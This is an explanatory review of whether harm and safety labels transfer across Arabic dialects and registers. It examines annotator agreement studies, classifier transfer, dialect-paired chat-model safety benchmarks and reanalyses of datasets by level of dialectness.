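# Whether safety labels transfer across Arabic dialects and registers

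## Arabic varieties, safety labels and what transfer means

Arabic has more than 420 million native speakers and is an official language of 24 countries. Companies that moderate Arabic posts, and developers who train chat models to refuse harmful requests, depend on safety labels, which mark a text as harmful or harmless or identify the kind of harm it contains. One set of labels often has to cover formal Arabic, many spoken dialects, and texts that mix these with each other or with French and English. Transfer means that a label, or a system trained on labels, stays correct when the text changes from one of these forms to another.

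### The standard language and the dialects

Diglossia is a community's use of one language variety for formal purposes and another for everyday life. Arabic was one of Charles Ferguson's examples when he set out the idea in the 1950s. The formal variety is now Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), the language of schoolbooks, news and law. Trentman and Shiri (2020), in *The Mutual Intelligibility of Arabic Dialects*, describe it as a modernised Classical Arabic, with a larger vocabulary and less of the older grammar. MSA is much the same in Rabat as in Baghdad. Children learn their regional dialect at home and MSA later, mostly at school.

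The dialects fall into regional groups. Maghrebi is spoken in Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia and Libya. Egyptian is familiar far beyond Egypt from film and television, and researchers often widen the group to "Nile Basin" to include Sudan. Levantine is spoken in Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and Palestine, and Gulf Arabic in the Arabian Peninsula. Linguists often count Iraqi and Yemeni separately, though many datasets have no label for them. The groups differ in pronunciation, grammar and ordinary vocabulary. For example, the MSA consonant q can become g, k or a glottal stop, depending on the dialect and the word. The groups also overlap. Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater (2024), in *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*, point out that some sentences are natural in several dialects, so no single dialect label is right for them.

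There is little research on how well speakers of different Arabic dialects understand one another. Trentman and Shiri's review of it finds high intelligibility between neighbouring dialects, and also between distant ones in face-to-face conversation. In one set of conversations, words that differed between the speakers' dialects caused problems only 10 times out of 64, because the speakers had ways of working round them. An annotator reading a comment can't ask the writer what a word means. North African dialects have a reputation for being hard to understand, and other Arabs often expect North Africans to adapt their speech. This is partly stigma and partly unfamiliarity, since much of what listeners understand of a dialect comes from having heard it before. Trentman and Shiri also ran a listening test with 55 native speakers and 62 learners, in which skill in MSA did not predict how well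 a person understood an unfamiliar dialect. If reading works the same way, an MSA exam is a poor way to pick annotators for dialect comments.

In *The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation*, Abu Farha and Magdy (2022) asked 22 native speakers to name the variety of 1,400 written sentences whose writers had stated their own dialect. The annotators, half of whom were Egyptian, were right in 65% of their judgements on Egyptian sentences, 59% on MSA, 48% on Gulf, 26% on Maghrebi and 16% on Levantine. But people can understand a dialect without being able to name it, and Levantine speakers recognised only 29% of the Levantine sentences although they presumably understood nearly all of them. The low scores probably owe as much to overlap between dialects as to incomprehension.

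Social media brought a great deal of dialect into writing, and according to Keleg and colleagues, a typical user's text mixes dialect with MSA. They measure this mixture with ALDi, an automatic score of how dialectal a sentence is. The dialects have no standard spelling. Writers also switch into French or English, or write Arabic in Latin letters and digits (Arabizi).

These differences matter more for safety labels because a word can be offensive in one dialect and ordinary in another. Diab (2014), an Egyptian-Belgian journalist living in Jerusalem, gives the example of *marra* in *‘I’ll kill you/buy you dinner’ and other Arabic gaffes*. In many dialects it is the normal word for a woman, but in Egypt it is derogatory and comes close to calling her promiscuous. An Egyptian annotator may therefore see an insult that a writer from elsewhere never intended, and an annotator from elsewhere may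 miss an Egyptian insult. This is a columnist's observation, not a corpus count, but people who build datasets share the concern. In *Hate speech detection with ADHAR*, Charfi, Besghaier and colleagues (2024) give it as a reason for recording the dialect of every tweet in their corpus, which contains 4,240 tweets in MSA and four dialect groups.

### How a text gets its label

The labelling guidelines for *Arabic Offensive Language on Twitter* (2020) had four labels. An offensive tweet contains an explicit or implicit insult or attack on other people, or inappropriate language. Hate speech is an offensive tweet that targets a group for a shared trait such as race or ethnicity. The other two labels were vulgar and, for everything else, clean. Annotators labelled 1,915 of 10,000 tweets offensive, and 506 of those hate speech. The researchers also noticed tweets that contained offensive words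 but did not deserve the offensive label because of what the writer meant. This exception is sensible but hard for an outsider to apply, because someone who half understands a dialect can spot a rude word but will struggle to judge the intention behind it.

Several people then label each text, usually three in the 15 public datasets that Keleg and colleagues examined. In those datasets, texts were randomly assigned to native Arabic speakers, regardless of the text's dialect. When annotators disagree, the dataset normally keeps the majority label. Suppose one Egyptian and two Tunisians label an Egyptian comment that uses *marra* as an insult, and the Tunisians take it for the ordinary word. The comment enters the dataset as clean by two votes to one, although the only annotator who understood it disagreed. Many datasets are released with only the final label, so users often can't see such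 disagreements. Keleg and colleagues found 28 datasets that might have suited their study and, after writing to the creators, could use 15.

Other teams handle annotator disagreement differently. *An Annotated Corpus of Arabic Tweets for Hate Speech Analysis* (2025) kept every answer when annotators agreed that a tweet was offensive but named different target groups. Charfi and colleagues had a second annotator label each tweet without seeing the first label, and allowed "Discuss" as an answer. The three annotators then met to discuss the difficult cases and dropped any tweet that they all found unclear.

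Datasets for testing chat models contain requests to a machine rather than posts about a person. For *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had regional teams write 24,051 such requests in MSA and in Syrian, Egyptian, Algerian, Palestinian and Moroccan Arabic. The teams wrote harmful and harmless versions, and colleagues checked one another's labels. A team leader decided when discussion did not resolve a disagreement. About 11% of the requests needed discussion or a ruling on at least one point.

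### Measuring agreement and error

Raw agreement between annotators flatters a dataset in which most texts are harmless. Take two annotators, A and B, who label the same 100 comments:

| | B: offensive | B: clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: offensive | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| A: clean | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 12 + 72 = 84 comments, or 0.84. But two people who handed out labels at random in the same proportions would also agree quite often: 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the time on "offensive" and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 on "clean", which makes 0.68. Cohen's kappa asks how much of the remaining room the annotators covered:

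κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa depends on the mix of texts. If each annotator had labelled half of the comments offensive, chance agreement would be 0.5, and the same 84 agreements would give a kappa of 0.68.

Zaghouani and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 for labeling content safe or unsafe, before any discussion, and between 0.72 (harassment) and 0.89 (adult content) for specific types of harm. Charfi and colleagues report 0.95, which is unusually high for hate speech. Their collection rules partly explain this, because they included only tweets that clearly expressed hatred or clearly did not. More importantly, kappa measures consistency, not correctness, so the perfect agreement between the two Tunisians in the example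 above doesn't show that their labels are right.

A classifier, a program that assigns labels automatically, can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless text that it marks as harmful, which in moderation means a post is wrongly deleted. A false negative is a harmful text that it lets through. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between these errors. If 20 of 100 comments are offensive, a classifier that labels every comment clean is 80% accurate but catches none of the offensive comments.

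Researchers therefore prefer Macro-F1. For each class, they compute precision (the share of texts given the label that belong to the class) and recall (the share of texts in the class that were given the label), and combine them as F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the plain average of the classes' F1 scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The useless classifier has an F1 of 0.89 on clean comments and 0 on offensive ones, so its Macro-F1 is 0.44.

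The best classifier Zaghouani and colleagues tested was MARBERTv2, a language model already trained on about a billion Arabic tweets, which they trained further on their own labels. On 4,810 test requests it made 79 false negatives and 64 false positives. These similar counts probably reflect different error rates, because about four fifths of the dataset is unsafe. If the test requests have the same mix, the classifier missed about 2% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged nearly 7% of the safe ones. The F1 scores would then be roughly 0.98 for unsafe requests and 0.93 for safe ones, in line with the reported Macro-F1 of 0.95.

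All of these scores measure agreement with human labels, so when annotators misread a dialect, a classifier that makes the same mistake is scored as correct.

### Three questions about transfer

Safety labels can transfer across Arabic varieties in three senses. In the first, annotators who speak another variety would give the same label. In the second, a classifier trained on labelled text in one variety works on text in another. In the third, a chat model that learned a refusal in one variety also refuses in another. Developers call a model harmless when its responses neither help anyone to do harm nor are abusive themselves. Refusal training uses labelled examples or judgements to teach a model to decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

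A good answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others, as the ADHAR corpus shows. Its annotators agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.95), yet when Charfi and colleagues trained a simple neural network on one variety and tested it on another, accuracy ranged from 0.64 (Egyptian to Gulf) to 0.84 (Gulf to Levantine). Guessing would get about half right, and the same type of network reached 0.90 when trained on all the varieties together. High agreement among annotators therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier trained on one variety will work well on another. It also doesn't show whether people unfamiliar with a dialect would label it the same way, because every annotator had at least good exposure to the dialect they labelled.

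A safety classifier can also be weak on a dialect without chat models complying with every harmful request in it. Zaghouani and colleagues' classifier had a Macro-F1 of 0.85 on Moroccan requests and at least 0.95 on each of the other five varieties. When they sent 500 harmful requests, spread over the varieties, to seven chat models, the share of unsafe responses was between 0.2% and 4.6%. These percentages don't establish that the models reliably refuse harmful requests in Moroccan, because they pool all the varieties, and the model that judged the responses tended to miss unsafe ones and agreed with a human checker only 77.7% of the time.

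A proper test has to put the same request in each variety. In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) built one with 8,270 harmful prompts, each in MSA and five dialects. They argue that people are likely to address a chat model in their own dialect, but that existing Arabic safety tests use only MSA, don't label the variety, or don't express the same intent across varieties. Results from even a paired test need careful reading, because a model that cannot follow a request in Moroccan Arabic may produce a muddled, useless reply that a judge will count as safe.

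### Why a label might not transfer

When a safety label fails to transfer, the simplest explanation is that the annotator or model did not understand the text. If so, errors should be rare in text close to MSA and common in strongly dialectal text, especially when the dialect is remote from the annotator's own. Exposure should help, so someone from Amman who grew up with Egyptian films should do better on Egyptian than on Algerian. Rewriting the text in the annotator's own dialect should remove most of the disagreement. A model with this problem should also do poorly on tasks unrelated to safety, such as translation. The direction of the errors is harder to predict, because an annotator who is unsure of the meaning may guess, label the text unsafe because of one familiar insult, or label it safe.

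Communities may also understand a text equally well but judge it by different norms. A joke about religion or a remark on how a woman dresses could be acceptable in one country and abusive in another. Disagreement of this kind should be greater between communities than within them, go in the same direction across texts, and be concentrated in certain topics. It should remain after translation and appear even in MSA, which educated readers everywhere understand. Zaghouani and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels reflect the cultural and legal setting of the regions that took part and may not carry over to others. In a single case, it can be hard to tell a difference in norms from a misreading. An Egyptian who objects to a Syrian's *marra* may have misread the word, or may know what the Syrian meant and still think that nobody should write it.

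Too little training data is a problem only for models. If it explains the errors, native speakers should agree with one another where the model is wrong, and the gap should narrow as developers add text in the neglected variety. Training data includes both labelled examples and the much larger body of raw text from which a model first learns the language. A shortage of labelled examples can't fully explain the weak Moroccan score, because the classifier reached 0.95 on Algerian, which had the fewest requests of any variety in the dataset (984, against 2,393 for Moroccan).

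Zaghouani and colleagues suspect that the raw text contained too little Maghrebi Arabic. If so, the classifier should also struggle with Algerian. It does somewhat when it has to name the kind of harm, scoring 0.80 on Algerian and 0.69 on Moroccan against 0.91 on MSA, but hardly at all when it only has to tell safe from unsafe. The test set has only 193 Algerian requests, too few to conclude much from the difference.

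A model that has seen little Moroccan Arabic will understand little of it, so scarce data and poor comprehension often occur together. Testing comprehension separately can help to distinguish them. If a model translates a Moroccan threat correctly but still labels it safe, it understood the words, and the fault is more likely to lie in the labelled examples. There may have been too few of them, or annotators with other norms may have marked such threats as harmless.

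## Experiments with annotators inside and outside their own dialect

If understanding a dialect affects the labels people give, they should label texts in their own dialect differently from texts in others. Two studies from 2022 tested this, one on hate speech and one on sarcasm. Both pairs of researchers reported a difference and recommended native speakers as annotators. But the hate speech results don't show whether annotators understood their own dialect better or were kinder to its speakers, and native speakers' advantage on sarcasm was inconsistent.

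### Moroccan annotators and posts from ten countries

Bergman and Diab (2022), both then at Meta, compared two sets of labels on Facebook posts in *Towards Responsible Natural Language Annotation for the Varieties of Arabic*. They sampled about 3,000 posts each from Algeria, Morocco, Libya, Syria, Iraq, Lebanon, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Sudan and Yemen. Annotators living in Morocco had already labelled all the posts. Experts with native command of each country's Arabic removed posts that came from elsewhere, then relabelled the rest, choosing "delete" for hateful posts and "ignore" for harmless ones. Bergman and Diab don't give the size of either group.

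Measured against the experts' labels, the Morocco-based annotators were most accurate on Moroccan posts, at 87%. They were also more lenient on these posts, needing stronger signs of hatred before choosing "delete". The difference was statistically significant against every other country except Saudi Arabia. Bergman and Diab show the leniency in a chart without printing the numbers, and they give no accuracy figures for the other nine countries. The direction of the effect is clear, but it is not clear how many posts it affected.

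Some of their examples show how a misreading could make an annotator look strict. *Zamel* is a common slur in Morocco but a type of singing in Yemen. A Levantine phrase that wishes someone good health means "go to hell" in Moroccan Arabic.

However, only the Morocco-based group labelled posts from other countries, so the Moroccan posts may simply have been easier to judge. The Moroccan experts agreed with one another 92% of the time, and the Egyptian experts only 64%. A Moroccan can hardly be expected to match the Egyptian experts' labels when they disagree that often among themselves. The experts had also proved their knowledge of the country, so the comparison can't separate the effect of dialect from that of expertise.

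The Saudi exception may be due to the small number of Saudi posts or to the share written in MSA, since either could have hidden a difference. The experts judged that 74% of the Arabic posts in the Saudi sample were not Saudi. More than one expert labelled 91 of the remaining posts, or 26%, which puts the whole Saudi set at about 350 posts. Nearly a third of the Saudi material was in MSA.

The result for Algerian material is harder to explain. Algeria borders Morocco, and 27% of the material was in MSA, yet the annotators were stricter on it than on Moroccan posts. Bergman and Diab note that local political vocabulary often makes Algerian Arabic unintelligible to Moroccans, but wariness of Algerians would produce the same pattern in the data.

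### Telling leniency from understanding

Bergman and Diab offer two explanations for their result. Annotators who fully understand a post may notice the irony or idiom that makes it harmless, or they may give members of their own community a benefit of the doubt that they refuse to others. Under the first explanation, native annotators correct mistakes, but under the second they may also let through some hateful posts from their own community.

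The measure of leniency came from signal detection theory, which treats each judgement as a reading on a scale of hatefulness. Readings for harmless posts scatter around a low value and readings for hateful posts around a higher one. The annotator deletes any post whose reading passes a threshold. In the textbook version, two quantities describe the annotator:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

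H is the share of hateful posts that the annotator deletes, F is the share of harmless posts deleted, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity (d′) is the ability to tell the two kinds of post apart. The threshold (c) is higher for a more lenient annotator. Here are some invented figures for Moroccan annotators:

| | Hateful posts deleted | Harmless posts deleted | Sensitivity d′ | Threshold c |
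|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moroccan posts | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Syrian posts, often misread | 80% | 30% | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| Syrian posts, understood but judged harshly | 89% | 18% | 2.1 | −0.2 |

The threshold for Syrian posts is the same whether the annotators misread them or judge them harshly. Sensitivity differs between the two cases, but Bergman and Diab report only the threshold. Accuracy is of limited help because it falls in both cases. If one post in ten is hateful, accuracy drops from 89% on the Moroccan posts to 71% on the Syrian posts if the annotators misread them, and to 83% if they judge them harshly.

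Bergman and Diab doubt that the annotators were too lenient with Moroccan posts, because the annotators' labels closely matched those of the Moroccan experts. They conclude that the annotators either misunderstood foreign posts or judged outsiders more strictly. But the experts on Moroccan posts belong to the same community as the annotators. If both groups excuse the same things, their labels will match, and their shared leniency will be counted as accuracy.

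### Sarcasm, where the writer knows the answer

Sarcasm offers a better check because the writer knows whether a sentence was meant literally. A reader who takes a sarcastic remark at face value has misread it, however tolerant that reader is. The writer's intent doesn't settle whether a post is hate speech, since a post can demean people without the writer thinking of it as hateful. Sarcasm is still relevant because it is one of the things Bergman and Diab suspect outsiders of missing.

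The 1,400 sentences that Abu Farha and Magdy gave to their 22 annotators came with the writers' own statements about sarcasm. Only 200 were sarcastic. The researchers collected five labels per sentence, 7,000 in all, and calculated F1 for the sarcastic class. The columns below give the variety of the sentence:

| Annotators' own dialect | Egyptian | Levantine | Gulf | Maghrebi | MSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
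| Egyptian (11 people) | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Levantine (6) | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Gulf (1) | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Maghrebi (4) | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Sarcastic sentences | 131 of 520 | 22 of 168 | 10 of 176 | 21 of 54 | 16 of 482 |

Abu Farha and Magdy conclude that annotators generally did best on Egyptian and on their own dialect. They base this on comparing scores along a row, which is risky because F1 tends to be higher where sarcasm is more common. An annotator who was equally good at every dialect, catching 70% of the sarcastic sentences and wrongly flagging 10% of the others, would get an F1 of 0.75 on the Maghrebi sentences and 0.42 on the Gulf ones.

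Comparing scores within a column is safer, and most of the native speakers' advantage disappears in that comparison. Levantine speakers did slightly better than Egyptians on Egyptian sentences, and Egyptians did slightly better than Levantine speakers on Levantine ones. Levantine speakers matched Maghrebi speakers on Maghrebi sentences, although none of the Levantine speakers who labelled those sentences claimed to know the dialect. Native speakers beat the average of the other three groups only on Gulf (0.40 against 0.30) and Maghrebi (0.74 against 0.62) sentences. The 0.40 comes from one person's 62 labels, of which probably three or four were on sarcastic sentences.

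A different comparison gives somewhat better evidence for comprehension. Egyptians scored 0.63 on Egyptian sentences that they recognised as Egyptian and 0.33 on those they mistook for another variety. The corresponding scores for Maghrebi speakers on Maghrebi sentences were 0.96 and 0.18, though from only 43 labels. But a very colloquial sentence may be easier both to place and to recognise as a joke. The pattern also has exceptions, such as Egyptians scoring lower on Gulf sentences that they placed correctly (0.13) than on those they misplaced (0.35).

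With so few annotators, differences between individuals could easily account for gaps of this size. The seven women, for example, scored higher than the fifteen men on all four dialects, with 0.73 against 0.60 on Maghrebi sentences. The study therefore gives only weak support for the idea that outsiders misread hateful posts, and almost none for Egyptian and Levantine sarcasm.

### Disagreement over values

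Annotators can also understand every word and still disagree about what counts as abuse. *ArMIS* (Almanea and Poesio, 2022) studied this with tweets about women collected during a heated debate over reforms in Saudi Arabia. Three people labelled 964 of the tweets, written in a mixture of dialects, as misogynistic or not. They were a woman who described herself as religiously liberal, a woman who described herself as moderate, and a conservative man. The annotators received a list of six kinds of misogyny, including stereotyping and threats of violence, but were instructed to judge from their own perspective.

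The liberal woman marked 311 tweets as misogynistic, the moderate woman 448 and the conservative man 424. Agreement was lowest between the liberal woman and the conservative man (kappa 0.44), compared with 0.57 between the two women and 0.55 between the moderate woman and the man. These figures imply that the three disagreed on about 330 tweets, roughly a third of the corpus.

Almanea and Poesio think that belief mattered more than gender, because the moderate woman's total was close to the man's and far from the other woman's. But annotators with similar totals can still label many tweets differently. The kappa of 0.55 means that the moderate woman and the man disagreed on about 210 tweets, slightly more than the roughly 200 on which the two women differed.

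In a follow-up, 16 women and 16 men judged 11 especially controversial tweets from the corpus. The five liberals answered "misogyny" 80% of the time, the 24 moderates 72% and the three conservatives 39%. Liberals were now the most likely to see misogyny, whereas in the main corpus the liberal woman had seen the least. The choice of tweets may explain the reversal, or she may not have been a typical liberal. Among the men, liberals and moderates both answered "misogyny" 73% of the time, so only the three conservatives differed. The follow-up included no conservative women.

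Almanea and Poesio don't report the annotators' dialects, so misread words may still explain some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. Two of the most frequent words in the corpus are "deficient" and "mind", from a well-known religious saying that women are deficient in mind and religion. Arabic speakers are likely to understand the saying whatever their dialect, but they may well disagree about whether repeating it is misogynistic.

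Annotators don't always disagree so much about misogyny. In *Let-Mi* (Mulki and Ghanem, 2021), two women and a man labelled Levantine tweets. Kappa was 0.86 between the women and 0.81 to 0.82 between each woman and the man. The women were more sensitive to violent threats, and all three disagreed about sarcasm. Almanea and Poesio suggest that agreement is high when annotators happen to share biases. If so, a few religious Egyptians and a few secular Moroccans could disagree for reasons that have little to do with dialect or nationality, and a researcher who recorded only their dialects would not notice.

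### The missing experiment

The obvious next step is to have speakers of several dialects label the same texts for harm. In 2024, Keleg and colleagues hoped someone would re-annotate existing datasets in a controlled experiment, but nobody appears to have published one by late 2026. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) recruited native speakers of three dialects to label sexism, but each group labelled only comments in its own dialect.

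*Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP* (Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy, 2025) has the closest design. It used judgements of 978 sentences by 33 people, three from each of 11 countries. The annotators decided whether a speaker from their own country could have written each sentence and, if so, how dialectal it was. More than half of the sentences were acceptable in several regions. Maghrebi annotators gave lower dialectness ratings than annotators from other regions on sentences that both groups accepted. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was 0.09 with the Nile Basin, 0.13 with the Levant and 0.14 with the Gulf and Yemen. So people from different regions can find a sentence natural in their own dialect and still rate its dialectness differently. It is unknown whether the same happens with judgements of harm.

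Two other studies from 2026 include annotators working on their own dialects, but neither concerns harm. For *SHAMS* (2026), a benchmark for Levantine pronunciation, Palestinian annotators added vowel marks to transcripts while listening to the recordings. They agreed slightly more on Palestinian speech (kappa 0.911) than on other Levantine speech (0.883). In *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (2026), ten people judged whether Arabic sentences written in Latin letters came from their own country, and annotators from the same country sometimes disagreed.

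Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy did not claim to have shown differences between countries, because three annotators from a country may simply be three people who tend to give high ratings. Instead, they pooled the annotators into regions and used a permutation test, which shuffles people between two groups thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones.

With three annotators from each of two countries, there are only 20 ways to assign the six people to the two countries. Even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in 20, a p-value of 0.05. Adding a thousand texts would not change this, because they would only measure the same six people more precisely.

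In ArMIS, only one annotator from each level of belief labelled the main corpus. Some of Almanea and Poesio's p-values are below one in a million, but they are calculated over tweets rather than annotators. They are good evidence that these particular people judged differently, but very little evidence about liberals or conservatives in general. Similarly, if Bergman and Diab had only a few Moroccan annotators, their thousands of posts can't make up for that.

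Ten annotators, five from each of two countries, can be split into two equal groups in 252 ways, so a permutation test could give a p-value as low as 0.004. Each country's annotators would need to label posts from both countries, so that researchers did not mistake differences between the posts for differences between the annotators. If the annotators also explained each post in their own words, researchers could set aside the posts that had been misread and check whether the annotators still disagreed about the rest.

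## Reanalyses of published datasets by level of dialectness

If annotators often fail to understand texts in other dialects, they should disagree more on strongly dialectal texts than on texts close to MSA. Keleg and colleagues (2024) tested this by reanalysing datasets with randomly assigned annotators, measuring how dialectal each text was with the ALDi score. Agreement fell with dialectness for most kinds of label, but for offensive language and hate speech it clearly fell in only one of three datasets.

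### How ALDi scores a text

ALDi (Arabic Level of Dialectness) measures how far a sentence departs from MSA. *ALDi* (Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy, 2023) based the score on 127,835 reader comments and article sentences from newspaper websites in Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. Crowd workers had rated each text for an earlier project as MSA, a little dialectal, mixed or mostly dialectal. Keleg and colleagues converted these ratings to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, then averaged the ratings for each text, usually three. For example, two raters called a comment praising an Egyptian minister MSA, and one called it a little dialectal, perhaps because it opened with "bravo". The comment's score is therefore (0 + 0 + 1/3) / 3 = 0.11.

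They then trained an Arabic language model, MarBERT, to predict the averages so that it could score new texts. Its typical error (root mean square) was 0.18, about half a step on the rating scale. The raters agreed only moderately (kappa 0.44), which limits how accurate any such model can be.

ALDi doesn't show which dialect a text is in. *NADI 2024*, a competition in identifying Arabic dialects, included two tweets with similar ALDi scores, 0.58 and 0.64. Annotators accepted the first as Palestinian, Sudanese or Yemeni and the second as Algerian, Palestinian or Yemeni. A Sudanese annotator might struggle with only the second.

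A high score also doesn't mean that outsiders will find a text hard. The model gives short Egyptian sentences a score of about 0.9 simply because they contain the Egyptian form of "not", which many other Arabs know from films. And texts at the same level can differ in difficulty. Keleg and colleagues class both an Egyptian and a Levantine version of "the man cheered us" as slightly dialectal, but the Egyptian word for "man" differs from the MSA word by one letter, while the Levantine word has a different origin.

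The same score may also reflect different levels of dialectness in different regions. Few of the comments used to train the model were Maghrebi, and Maghrebi annotators tend to rate the same sentences lower than other Arab annotators do.

Keleg and colleagues (2025) compared 11 countries and found that sentences with higher ALDi tended to be accepted by speakers from fewer countries. The correlation was −0.52 with human ratings of ALDi and −0.45 with automatic scores. *The Arabic Generality Score* (Shaban, 2025) proposes a complementary measure of how widely a word is used across dialects. This measure may be more useful than distance from MSA for predicting whether an annotator from elsewhere will understand a text.

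### Agreement on 15 sets of labels

The 15 datasets in the 2024 reanalysis are 15 sets of labels on nine collections of texts, because some collections have labels for two or three tasks. Keleg and colleagues scored every text with the ALDi model and sorted the texts into ten equal bins from 0 to 1. For each bin, they calculated the share of texts that all annotators had given the same label. They then correlated these shares with the bin midpoints and fitted a straight line. A slope of −10 means that the share of texts with full agreement falls by ten percentage points as the score rises from 0 to 1.

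Twelve of the 15 sets did not involve identifying dialects. In eight of these, agreement fell significantly as dialectness rose. The slopes were steepest for sarcasm, from −25 to −41, and the slope for stance (whether a tweet was for or against something) was −22. The results were similar with four or twenty bins, and when the researchers dropped texts scoring below 0.1. But the eight results are not all independent, because the sets come from only five collections and three of them label practically the same 4,000 tweets.

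The abstract reports strong evidence for the hypothesis in 11 of the 15 datasets. In three of those 11, annotators had to name the dialect, and agreement rises towards the top of the scale because a strongly dialectal sentence offers more clues to its origin. This is useful for assigning texts to annotators, but it isn't evidence that dialect makes harm harder to judge. Among the 12 datasets with other labels, eight show strong evidence for the hypothesis.

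Three of the 12 sets concern harm. The YouTube dataset has 15,050 comments on nine videos, labelled as hate speech or not by an Iraqi, an Egyptian and a Libyan. The Deleted Comments Dataset consists of about 32,000 comments removed from Al Jazeera's website, with the labels clean, offensive and obscene. MPOLD has 4,000 comments on news from Twitter, Facebook and YouTube. Keleg (2026), in *Improving the Modeling of Arabic Varieties in NLP*, his doctoral thesis, gives these slopes, with an asterisk where the correlation is statistically significant:

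| Dataset | All comments | Majority label harmless | Majority label harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | −11.8* | −14.0* | −0.8 |
| Deleted Comments | −3.2 | −10.6* | −2.4 (offensive), +36.6* (obscene) |
| MPOLD | +10.7* | +9.1* | +6.3 |

The YouTube dataset is the only one in which annotator agreement across all comments falls as dialectness rises, as expected. In MPOLD, annotators agreed more on dialectal comments than on those close to Modern Standard Arabic (MSA).

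The result for the Deleted Comments Dataset depends on the method. The slope across bins is negative, but it weights every bin equally, although the largest holds 19,831 comments and the smallest 716. Keleg also fitted a logistic regression, which weights every comment equally, and found that agreement rose slightly, from 60% at a dialectness score of 0 to 63% at a score of 1. Since the two trends have opposite signs, the safest conclusion is that dialectness made little difference to overall agreement on these comments.

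In the same regressions, annotators failed to agree fully on about 22% of the YouTube comments, 24% of those in MPOLD and 40% of the deleted comments at a score of 0, which corresponds to MSA. Most educated Arabs can read MSA, so incomprehension is unlikely to be the main reason. Vague guidelines, careless work or different ideas of what is hateful could all contribute. In the YouTube dataset, the figure rises to 34% at a score of 1, so roughly two thirds of the disagreement on the most dialectal comments would be expected on MSA comments too.

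### Why harmless texts divide annotators

Keleg and colleagues also split the texts by majority label. Agreement fell most consistently on texts the majority marked as neutral in sentiment, not offensive, or not sarcastic. It mostly stayed level or rose on texts the majority marked as offensive or sarcastic.

They suggest that annotators may need only one familiar insult to agree that a comment is offensive, even if the rest is unintelligible to them, but have to understand all of it to call it harmless. One example is a YouTube comment with an ALDi score of 0.98 that contains the MSA insult "you insect". All three annotators marked it as hate speech. Such cues don't always produce agreement, though. On a tweet about the singer Ricky Martin that includes "I found him disgusting", two annotators chose negative sentiment and one chose positive.

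If annotators rely on insults in this way, steady agreement on harmful labels is only weak evidence that the labels are correct. Three annotators who recognise only the insult will also agree that a text is harmful when the writer is teasing a friend or quoting abuse to condemn it. Some false positives in dialectal texts may therefore have unanimous labels, and a researcher who checks only the texts on which annotators disagreed would miss them.

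However, sorting texts by their majority label can produce a similar pattern even when annotators understand all the texts equally well. In the Deleted Comments Dataset, clean comments were rarer in dialect. The counts in Keleg's charts imply that 21% of the comments scoring below 0.1 for dialectness had a majority label of clean, compared with about 12.5% of the others.

If each of three annotators mislabeled a random 16% of comments in both MSA and dialect, all three would agree on about 60% of comments in each group, which is close to the real figure. But some comments that a majority labeled clean would really be offensive, and one annotator would usually dissent on these. They would make up a larger share of the clean-majority comments where truly clean comments are rare, so full agreement on clean-majority comments would be 48% near MSA and 34% in the rest. The fall in the real data,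 a slope of −10.6, is no larger than this.

The artefact can't explain the YouTube result, because agreement there fell across all comments taken together. It also doesn't disprove the explanation based on insults, which is plausible. But the difference between harmless and harmful labels is weaker evidence of poor comprehension than it first appears.

Neither explanation covers MPOLD, where agreement on harmless comments rose with dialectness instead of falling. In his thesis, Keleg suggests that annotators noticed most comments were harmless and treated "not offensive" as the default, so they had less need to understand each one. He contrasts MPOLD, where 83% of comments were not offensive, with the other two harm datasets. But 61% of the YouTube comments were also harmless, and agreement on those fell. It also fell on non-sarcastic tweets in a dataset where 96% of tweets were not sarcastic.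 A default label doesn't seem enough to reverse the trend, so the MPOLD result remains unexplained.

### What else changes with dialectness

Comments in dialect are more likely than comments in MSA to be jokes, complaints or parts of a quarrel, which may be harder to label even for someone who understands every word.

One of the sarcasm datasets shows that agreement can fall with dialectness for reasons other than incomprehension. It contains the same 1,400 sentences that Abu Farha and Magdy used for their 2022 experiment. The estimated chance that all five annotators agreed drops from 74% at an ALDi score of 0 to 36% at a score of 1. But only 3% of the MSA sentences were sarcastic, compared with 20% of the dialectal ones. An annotator who answered "not sarcastic" to every MSA sentence would almost always be right, so agreement on them was easy. In the original experiment, native speakers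 had no consistent advantage on their own dialect, which also suggests that incomprehension doesn't explain much of the fall.

A similar problem could affect the YouTube dataset. Its comments came from only nine videos, and the comments in a bitter argument under one of them could have been both more dialectal and harder to judge.

For most of the 15 sets, Keleg and colleagues didn't know which dialects the annotators spoke, so they couldn't run the direct test of comparing an annotator's labels on familiar and unfamiliar dialects. Because assignment was random, some annotators did speak the dialect of the text they labelled. If poor comprehension does cause disagreement, agreement would therefore fall less than if none of them spoke it.

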